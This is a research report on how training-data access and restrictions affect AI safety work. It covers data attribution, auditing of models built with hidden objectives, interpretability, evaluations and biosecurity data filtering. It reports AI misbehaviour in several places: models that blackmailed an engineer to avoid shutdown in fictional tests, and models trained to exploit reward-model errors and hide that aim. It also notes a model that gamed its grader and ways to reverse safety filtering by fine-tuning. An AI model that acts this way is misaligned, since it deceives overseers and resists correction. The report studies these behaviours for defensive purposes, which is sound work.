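If a model lies to a user, a researcher might want to know which training documents taught it to. One approach is to estimate how the model's output would change if the developer had left a document out. Retraining the model once for every document is out of the question, so researchers approximate the answer with influence functions:

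influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(document) is the gradient of the model's loss on a training document, a list of numbers measuring how the loss changes with each parameter. It determines the direction in which training on that document pushes the model. Similarly, g(output) is the gradient of the loss on the output under study. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document made the output more likely, and the score is high. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse corrects for some parameters moving more easily than others. For a large model, H is far too big to compute exactly, so every practical method approximates it.

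Calculating influence functions requires both the model's parameters and the documents to be scored. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but without its corpus, researchers cannot score the documents it was trained on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It also describes a later study that linked models' reasoning to pretraining documents that show how to carry out a procedure.

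It has been unclear whether high-scoring documents are the responsible ones. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and trained a second model without them. If only the model trained with those sentences had learned the construction, the sentences must have taught it, and a good scoring method should rank them highly.

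The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those Sindlinger and colleagues had removed. The best figure for reflexive pronouns like "himself" was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the removed sentences perfectly. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the figure was at most 35%, though many of the other high-ranked sentences were still relevant, for instance because they mentioned the city but not the country. Influence functions therefore look useful for finding documents to investigate, but a high score alone doesn't show that a document is responsible for what the model learned.

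This experiment is also a fair test of whether licensed text is enough. Sindlinger and colleagues used up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. The sample worked well for grammar, but only 601 of the 7,731 facts in their test appeared in it often enough for a model to have a fair chance of learning them. They also trained a model on Wikipedia, which covered 3,221 of the facts. Wikipedia is openly licensed too, so the whole study used no unlicensed text. The models were small, and the study took about 1,730 hours of chip time.

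A simpler method is to search the corpus for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can find any phrase without reading the whole corpus. It then shows the longest and most unusual matches with their source documents, on average within about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model solved a competition problem, for example, the tool found one step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data.

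Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. Small changes can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name breaks the match.

Some work that inspects training data doesn't need a web corpus. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI read fine-tuning datasets and predict which kinds of misalignment they would cause, before anyone trained a model on them. Its forecasts were much better than chance, but not yet good enough to guide the choice of training data. Restrictions on web pages would barely affect this work, because fine-tuning datasets are small and researchers often make their own.

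Better tracing could also speed up capabilities. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge tracing methods by how much they help developers decide what to train on next. A developer could use the same tool to find the source of a dangerous behavior or to pick text that raises test scores.

### What models memorize and when they learn it

Other researchers study how a model changes during training. They need the corpus, the order in which the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. EleutherAI's Pythia models come with all three, and the OLMo models come with much the same materials.

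Memorization matters for safety because a model may repeat private information or dangerous instructions from its training data. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on memorization. The Pythia team predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. The team's first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Other work found that a model usually has to be trained on a passage repeatedly before it can reproduce it. Researchers who tried to tell from a Pythia model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data did barely better than guessing.

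If researchers usually can't infer from a model what its developer trained it on, as that last result suggests, they have to get that information from the developer.

Checkpoints also show when abilities appear. Biderman and colleagues describe how induction heads, the parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form abruptly early in training, at about the time the model gets better at learning from examples in its prompt. A half-trained copy of a large model is also a better guide to what the finished model will memorize than a smaller finished model is. If deception could be predicted this way, a developer could notice it early and change the data. Nobody has shown that it can be, and Biderman and colleagues present predicting safety-relevant behaviour as a goal.

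Researchers can reuse one set of checkpoints many times. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses saved checkpoints from an existing run to estimate the influence of training data without retraining a model. A restriction on new data wouldn't interfere with this kind of study, but a demand to withdraw an old corpus would.

### Lawsuits and secrecy

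In 2020 EleutherAI released the Pile, a corpus of about 300 billion tokens that it later used to train Pythia. The Pile included copyrighted text, and according to Kandpal and colleagues it became the target of a takedown under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners demand that a host remove their work. People who had already downloaded the Pile kept their copies, but others have a harder time repeating the Pythia research.

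Other open corpora are vulnerable in the same way. *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute built for pretraining research, and FineWeb both have open licences. But Kandpal and colleagues point out that such a licence covers only the collection, and the people who wrote the individual pages still own their text.

In their announcement of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues say that dozens of lawsuits have hardly changed how developers gather data but have "drastically decreased" what companies disclose about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to describe their pretraining data in some detail but have published much less since 2023. Researchers at some companies told Kandpal's team that they couldn't release their work on data because of lawsuits.

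Developers have an incentive to keep their data sources secret, because publishing them gives evidence to people who might sue, and they can train on the same text either way. But EleutherAI has a stake in the question because it campaigns for open data, and its informants are anonymous. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide a good training recipe from rivals, and those reasons would remain if the lawsuits ended.

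The best outside measure of what AI companies disclose is an annual index that scores them on 100 questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Releasing a model's parameters didn't guarantee openness about anything else, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30.

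The fall is hard to interpret because the index itself changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team changed the questions, raised the standard for several of them, and scored some companies for the first time. The average was 37 in 2023, so it rose before it fell, and lawsuits kept accumulating during those years. The index began too late to compare companies before and after the first suits. It supports the claim that developers are secretive about data but provides little evidence of why. It also isn't fully independent of the people making that claim, since the researcher Shayne Longpre worked on both the index and the Common Pile.

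The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Researchers may learn from the summary which kinds of sources a developer used, but it doesn't let them search the documents, which OLMoTrace and influence functions require.

If EleutherAI is even partly right, copyright lawsuits stop safety researchers outside the company from seeing what is in a developer's training data, while the developer keeps the data and loses hardly any time. Counting lost tokens would not capture this effect.

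### Licensed corpora, internal research and private access

People who favour restrictions can reasonably reply that researchers can move to licensed text, as Sindlinger and colleagues mostly did. The Common Pile release includes the final training mixture and checkpoints along with the models, so researchers can trace outputs and study memorization on a corpus that a copyright owner is much less likely to get taken down. That is an advantage over DCLM for research that takes years and depends on other people repeating it. Like the results of *Alignment Pretraining*, though, findings from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on patents and public-domain books may not hold for a leading model trained on much broader data.

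AI companies can also do this research themselves. They have the documents and enough chips, and their results would apply directly to the models people use. A restriction that affects only outsiders might therefore harm safety research less than it seems to. But other researchers can't check or build on work that companies keep internal, and if Kandpal and colleagues' informants are right, legal risk is one reason they do so. Baines and colleagues, working outside these companies, had to test alignment mid-training with their best guess at the method, which they say may not match what the leading companies do.

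A third possibility is to give auditors private access. OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, suggests how this could work, because it can run on any model whose provider has the full training data. A company could let an auditor search its corpus and see short extracts without handing over a copy. The auditor could then check, for example, whether the company had removed the weapons-related text it claimed to have removed. Companies might resist, since the same search would turn up copyrighted pages and personal information. They would want a promise that the results couldn't be used against them in court.

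Private access works better for checking a specific claim than for open-ended research. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can report that a filter worked but may not be able to publish the documents other scientists would need to repeat the analysis. Experiments that remove text from a corpus would also require the company to train a new model, or to let the auditor train one. Unless the law gives auditors a right of access, the company decides who gets access, as Reddit does with its research programme.

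## Safety work that needs little human-written text

Safety experiments that alter pretraining need a corpus the size of a small web crawl. But a lot of other safety research starts from a finished model and adds a modest amount of text, much of which another model can write. Restricting access to web pages or books would hardly slow this work directly, but it could slow it indirectly by delaying the models it depends on.

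### Training a model to follow written principles

Developers once taught models to avoid harmful answers by paying people to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers. In 2022 Anthropic replaced most of that labour with a list of 16 principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model they had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. They had the model criticise its own answer according to a principle and rewrite it, four times, picking a principle at random each time. They then trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

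In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues used these choices to train a scoring model for reinforcement learning.

People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a model wrote the other 140,335. Models made all 182,831 comparisons of harmfulness, although people still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. But some models trained for too long began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to hostile questions.

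OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt and had a reasoning model work through it before answering. A scoring model, also given the policy, filtered out poor answers. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted. It then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model. People wrote the policy, but nobody had to write example reasoning or answers. OpenAI trained its o1 model this way, and o1 was better than the earlier GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous.

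In a more recent example, a small amount of text greatly reduced bad behaviour. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. These 30 million tokens reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

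They then got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote the scenarios and the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the text mattered far more than the amount.

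The 3 million tokens are about a five-millionth of the pretraining corpus of the largest K2-Horizon model. The human contribution was mainly the constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its co-authors. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the constitution's length at more than 35,000 tokens and notes that Anthropic has effectively placed it in the public domain, so other developers can train on it too.

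### Building flawed models for auditors to examine

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. Researchers therefore build models with a known flaw and test whether auditors can find it without being told about it.

In 2025 Anthropic ran such a test, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 errors that the scoring models used in training might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They had one Claude model write 522,670 documents about these errors, including fake news articles and research abstracts, and trained another Claude model on the documents. They then rewarded the second model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began exploiting the other five too, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the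 scoring model. They also trained it to hide this aim.

Four teams then looked for the flaw.

| Team | What it used | Researcher-hours | Found the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's parameters and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | More than 70 | No |

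Team 3's result is the most informative. The team had the parameters but in practice only talked to the model, as Team 4 did, and it succeeded because it could search the training data for revealing phrases from the model's answers. Access to data therefore seems to explain why Team 3 succeeded and Team 4 failed. The comparison is imperfect, because the first three teams worked at Anthropic and the fourth didn't, and a colleague with the same access as the first two teams failed in a nine-hour trial. The test was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, since some of the documents stated the flaw outright.

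Those teams received 4.5 million passages of pretraining text, and all but about 450 came from Anthropic's ordinary corpus. Building the flawed model took hardly any human writing, but the successful audits involved searching a sample of a developer's real training data. If lawsuits make developers more secretive, outside auditors are more likely to be in Team 4's position.

Researchers can now practise on open copies. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and released it with all the documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 flawed models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Each was trained on either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents, then trained further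 not to confess.

The same approach works for studying how flaws develop. Anthropic trained some models on 149.9 million tokens about a Claude that reward hacks, to make them more prone to it, and others on 92.3 million tokens about a Claude that never does, to make them less prone.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers rarely mean anything, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates the list into a few "features" from a much larger set. People can recognise many of these features, such as "this text is in Chinese".

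If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f gives the strength of each feature, σ sets weak features to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild *x* from the features that remain. The researchers adjust the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second term keeps the description short, and λ sets how much brevity matters compared with accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team, *x* has 4,096 numbers and the menu has about 65,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once.

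Researchers don't need labeled data to train an autoencoder on a model's activations, but they have to run a lot of text through the model to produce those activations. If that text contains no classical Chinese, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for classical Chinese.

Companies can use their own data. The Qwen team took samples from its private pretraining data. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) covered every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using the same kind of text the models were pretrained on. For the chat versions, they took users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had Gemma write the replies. Google trained each autoencoder in its first suite, from 2024, on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens.

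Training these autoencoders takes by far the most human-written text of any work in this section, but the text can come from almost anywhere. The filtered Common Pile has nearly 30 times as much text as the largest amount any of them needed, and a narrower tool needs much less. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* used 110 million tokens of programming text for each layer, though for the unrelated purpose of helping to train a draft model, which speeds up a larger one. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists several open suites that David Chanin made alone for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

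A substitute corpus might miss features that matter in the model under study, but the open replication of Anthropic's test is somewhat reassuring. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an autoencoder that another company had trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, without the documents about scoring errors. It still had a feature that became active when the flawed model added needless decimal places or film recommendations, two of the invented errors. They ran no blind audit, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have noticed the feature.

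The usefulness of autoencoders is less certain. Team 1 used them to solve Anthropic's test in 90 minutes, but Marks and colleagues found that a simple search of the training data by meaning could have led to the same documents. In the AuditBench experiments, autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of flawed model. They may be more useful for fixing models. When a Qwen model answered an English question partly in Chinese, the Qwen team found a very active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an answer in English.

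### Testing for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour

Evaluations need carefully written tasks, but not many of them. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the margin of error is roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* at one half, 106 tasks give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, 438 give about 5, and 4,174 give about 1.5. A hundred tasks are enough to distinguish a model that misbehaves half the time from one that almost never does, but not to rank two similar models or estimate the rate of a very rare failure.

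The first two numbers come from real tests. Bai and colleagues wrote 438 pairs of answers to see whether models could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used 106 starting instructions from Petri, an AI agent that turns each instruction into a long conversation meant to provoke bad behaviour. (The third is the number of questions that Claude wrote for *Alignment Pretraining*.)

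The variety of test instructions matters more than their number. Petri's default instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. An AI auditor that could read the resulting conversations found the model's hidden flaw in 30.9% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for one that just talked to the model. The Petri conversations did help the auditor catch models that gave in to users too easily, but more instructions about sabotage would probably not have helped it find the other flaws.

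Specialists have to write the tasks and check the answers in tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. Their time costs far more than the text. They usually know the material already or can look it up, so a ban on copying web pages into training corpora wouldn't stop them.

Evaluators need to keep their tasks out of the training data. If a model has learned the answers, a test of dangerous abilities measures memory. A test of misbehaviour can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues saw this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to its blackmail test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. For their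 experiments, the researchers chose models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test.

An opt-out from AI training could therefore help evaluators who publish their tasks, provided that developers respect it and nobody reposts the tasks elsewhere.

### How much text each project used

The table lists the amounts. It omits theoretical safety research, such as proving when an AI system would let people switch it off, because that research needs no data.

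| Work | Text | Amount | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Principles | 16 | Researchers |
| | Harmful prompts | 42,496 | People |
| | Harmful prompts | 140,335 | A language model |
| | Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | People (choices between models' answers) |
| | Comparisons of harmfulness | 182,831 | Language models |
| Advice training for Claude | Conversations | 3 million tokens | Claude |
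| Anthropic's hidden-objective test | Documents about scoring errors | 522,670 | Claude |
| AuditBench, each model | Conversations or documents | 6,000 or 40,000 | Language models |
| Google's first autoencoder suite | Pretraining text | 4 billion to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder | Mostly people |
| Petri | Starting instructions | 106 | Its developers |

Opt-outs and licence fees for web pages would barely affect any of these projects. A rule about synthetic data could do more harm. If a legislature banned training on the output of models that learned from unlicensed text, researchers would lose most of the material in the table, including everything Claude wrote.

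### What does limit this work

Researchers outside AI companies are probably limited most by their access to models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, made the AuditBench conversations with a "helpful-only" Claude, which doesn't refuse to play a badly behaved AI. Companies have good reasons not to offer such a model to the public. Researchers elsewhere can use open-weight models instead, but these may be weaker.

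Companies can also study models they never release. OpenAI measures whether a model changes its behaviour to suit its grader by training copies of the model on documents that make different claims about what the grader rewards. Its example comes from a late checkpoint in capabilities-focused training. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. An outsider with access only to the finished product, after safety training, might never see this behaviour.

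Interpretability and auditing also use a lot of computing power. Google's first autoencoder suite took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for it, roughly 950 times the size of Olmo 3's entire pretraining corpus, so storing the activations was a much bigger problem than finding the text. AuditBench tested 13 sets of tools 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits. At 25,000 tokens per audit, the auditing agent wrote about 290 million tokens.

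Small groups can do this at a smaller scale, as Chanin did, but they sometimes have to leave parts out. The open replication omitted reinforcement learning because it can require complex infrastructure with little open-source support, and instead used a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Skilled staff and time are harder to cut back on. Even with full access and tools built in advance, Team 2 needed 31 researcher-hours to find one planted flaw. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work. If a restriction gave such teams another year, they could put it to use, as long as they kept their models and computing budgets.

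### Records of real conversations

Developers have records of users' conversations with their models, a source of human-written text that outsiders mostly lack. Safety researchers could use these records to find failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, a user may slowly persuade a chatbot to support a delusion in a way that no test designer would think of.

Public collections are a partial substitute. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations, and even Google's researchers used its prompts for Gemma Scope 2. But it dates from 2023, before many people used AI agents for long tasks. For ordinary conversations, both Sheshadri teams used prompts from UltraChat, another public dataset. Those prompts are good enough to keep a model's everyday behaviour normal during training, but they can't show how often a hidden flaw would affect real users.

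Publishing these records would expose medical questions, business secrets and other things that users never meant to share, and it would let rival developers train on the data. Letting vetted researchers search the records on a company's own computers would reduce both risks. The EU's data-access scheme may soon let some academics request such records from OpenAI.

Restrictions on web scraping do not change who holds these records. If anything, they make the records more valuable to developers as a source of fresh human text, which gives companies another reason to keep them private.

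### Whether safety research has to wait for stronger models

Critics of slowing AI argue that safety research slows down whenever capabilities do, so scarce text could hinder this work indirectly even if it doesn't directly. They say researchers have to study the newest models because older ones don't have the most important problems, and that they need strong models to help with the research.

Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat. That had been enough while people mainly used its models for chat, but it failed when the models began to act on their own with tools. Researchers could hardly have found this failure by studying a model that couldn't use tools.

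Stronger models are also better at helping with safety work. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harmful answers. OpenAI presents deliberative alignment as an example of using capabilities to improve safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes using stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones, and reports that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. The 3 million tokens of advice worked only because Claude could rewrite them well enough.

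The usual reply is that researchers are far from finished with the models they already have. AuditBench is built mainly on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model. With the best set of tools, its auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in only 58% of attempts, though it was allowed ten guesses each time. It succeeded much less often on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Auditors could work on improving these results for years without a new model.

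Lessons from older models can also carry over to newer ones. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic has used the resulting methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, which has improved the models' behaviour. But the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods will fare as models become more capable. They want more research on the failures of current models before AI transforms society. More time with today's models would help with that research, though it can't reveal failures that only a stronger model would have.

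The invented example from the beginning of the report can show how much this matters. Suppose a restriction lengthens capability work by a fraction *c*, a share *m* of safety work has to wait for new models, and losing data adds a further delay *d* to safety work. The total delay to safety work is then

s = m × c + d

As before, the restriction helps only if *c* is larger than *s*, which now means

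c × (1 − m) > d

If half of safety work has to wait and the restriction lengthens capability work by 2%, the restriction helps only if it directly delays safety work by less than 1%. Most of the projects in this section would meet that condition, because their *d* is close to zero. But the benefit is small. Even with no direct delay, researchers who would have finished 10 units of work would finish about 10.1.

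The share of safety work that has to wait, *m*, is also likely to grow. Today people still choose the experiments and write the principles, while models produce much of the text and run some of the audits. If AI systems eventually do nearly all safety research, *m* will be close to 1, and slowing capabilities will lead to almost no extra safety work, even if that work needs very little human-written text.

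## Limits aimed at dangerous biological data

Restricting training data can make AI safer without slowing its progress. If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, users who get around its safeguards can do less harm with it. Most tests of this idea concern biology, because a model that knows enough about pathogens might help someone cause a pandemic.

### Keeping dangerous text out of pretraining

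Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, often within a few hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether misuse becomes harder if the model never learns the dangerous knowledge.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the corpus for those terms and let through every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small model classified the rest as safe or unsafe. Running the filter took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training.

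For pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 8.42% of documents that the keyword search had flagged. For the last part of training, they compared this strict rule with the full two-stage filter, which removed about half as many documents. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, most of them from DCLM, the open corpus that Tice and colleagues also used. For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

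O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they kept only those that three other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. They observed no loss in the filtered models on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

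### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the sensitive documents. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly broke one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

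Ten thousand steps is still not much training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a run would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable documents. Getting the documents may be harder. The researchers who made the question set and the accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, and actually dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects a model better if the removed data is also hard to find elsewhere.

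The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and a model with a search tool could find that information itself. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

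O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can too, so the model adds less. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could even benefit from the weakness, by connecting the model to a sensitive database only for scientists it trusts.

### Later tests of filtering

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran at about the same time, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores on harmless tasks didn't fall significantly. A large model with written instructions was the best classifier of artificial test documents, but adding it to the filter slightly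 raised the score on harmful questions, which shows how hard it is to define harmful text.

Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual medical words and phrases, because a page about farming may contain a sentence about disease. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models. Removing medical words and phrases also slightly weakened the model's knowledge of biology.

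Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained without the medical phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

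The newest result is less encouraging about how well filtering withstands further training. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's loss. Also training the model against medical text raised this to about 2 million tokens, which is still very few. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and predicting medical text is easier than answering expert questions. But they suggest that filtering's apparent durability depends heavily on the test.

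Several developers report filtering their pretraining data for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. In its post on the paper *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complains that none of them describe their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much data was removed or whether the filtering worked.

Filtering is also inflexible. A company that wanted one model for the public and another for vetted virologists would have to pretrain both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that stores sensitive subjects in separate parts of a model, which the company can then delete or keep. With four parts, one training run gives 16 versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any production Claude model. If it works at full scale, companies could train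 on dangerous data and still withhold that knowledge from most users.

### Biological models without viral data

The same question applies to models trained on biological sequences instead of text. These models predict missing pieces of a protein or a genome, much as a language model predicts words. They are smaller than chatbots, and developers usually release their parameters.

The developers of two well-known biological models left viral data out of training for safety reasons. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all forms of life, but not on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the open ESM3 model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins,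 while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) reports that the gap in Evo 2's data weakened its predictions about human viruses. According to ScienceBlog, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses.

Evo 2 remains useful for other work. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes scientists using the model to study genetic risks for Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals.

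No version of Evo 2 was trained on the full data, so nobody knows exactly how much the exclusion weakened it. Maiwald and colleagues made this kind of comparison with an older protein model, training versions with and without viral proteins at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. With the full data, the largest model made better predictions about mutations than the smallest. Without viral proteins, the same increase in size produced 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Excluding only some groups of viruses mostly affected predictions for those groups.

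However, training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in chip time, even for the largest model. The sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay for them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

Developers currently decide for themselves what data to leave out. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model for studying viruses. Its developers judged the risk low enough to keep viral data, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training set infect humans. They may well be right, but another team could apply a looser standard to more dangerous data.

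### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed common rules for biological data in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026). The idea grew out of a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after the anniversary conference.

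The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A dataset's level depends on how much it is expected to help an AI model gain a dangerous ability, such as predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily. Measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour therefore rank higher than a plain genetic sequence. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the levels and the controls for each.

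| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (nearly all biological data) | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of who downloads what |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
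| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | As for BDL-3, with screening beforehand and closer monitoring |

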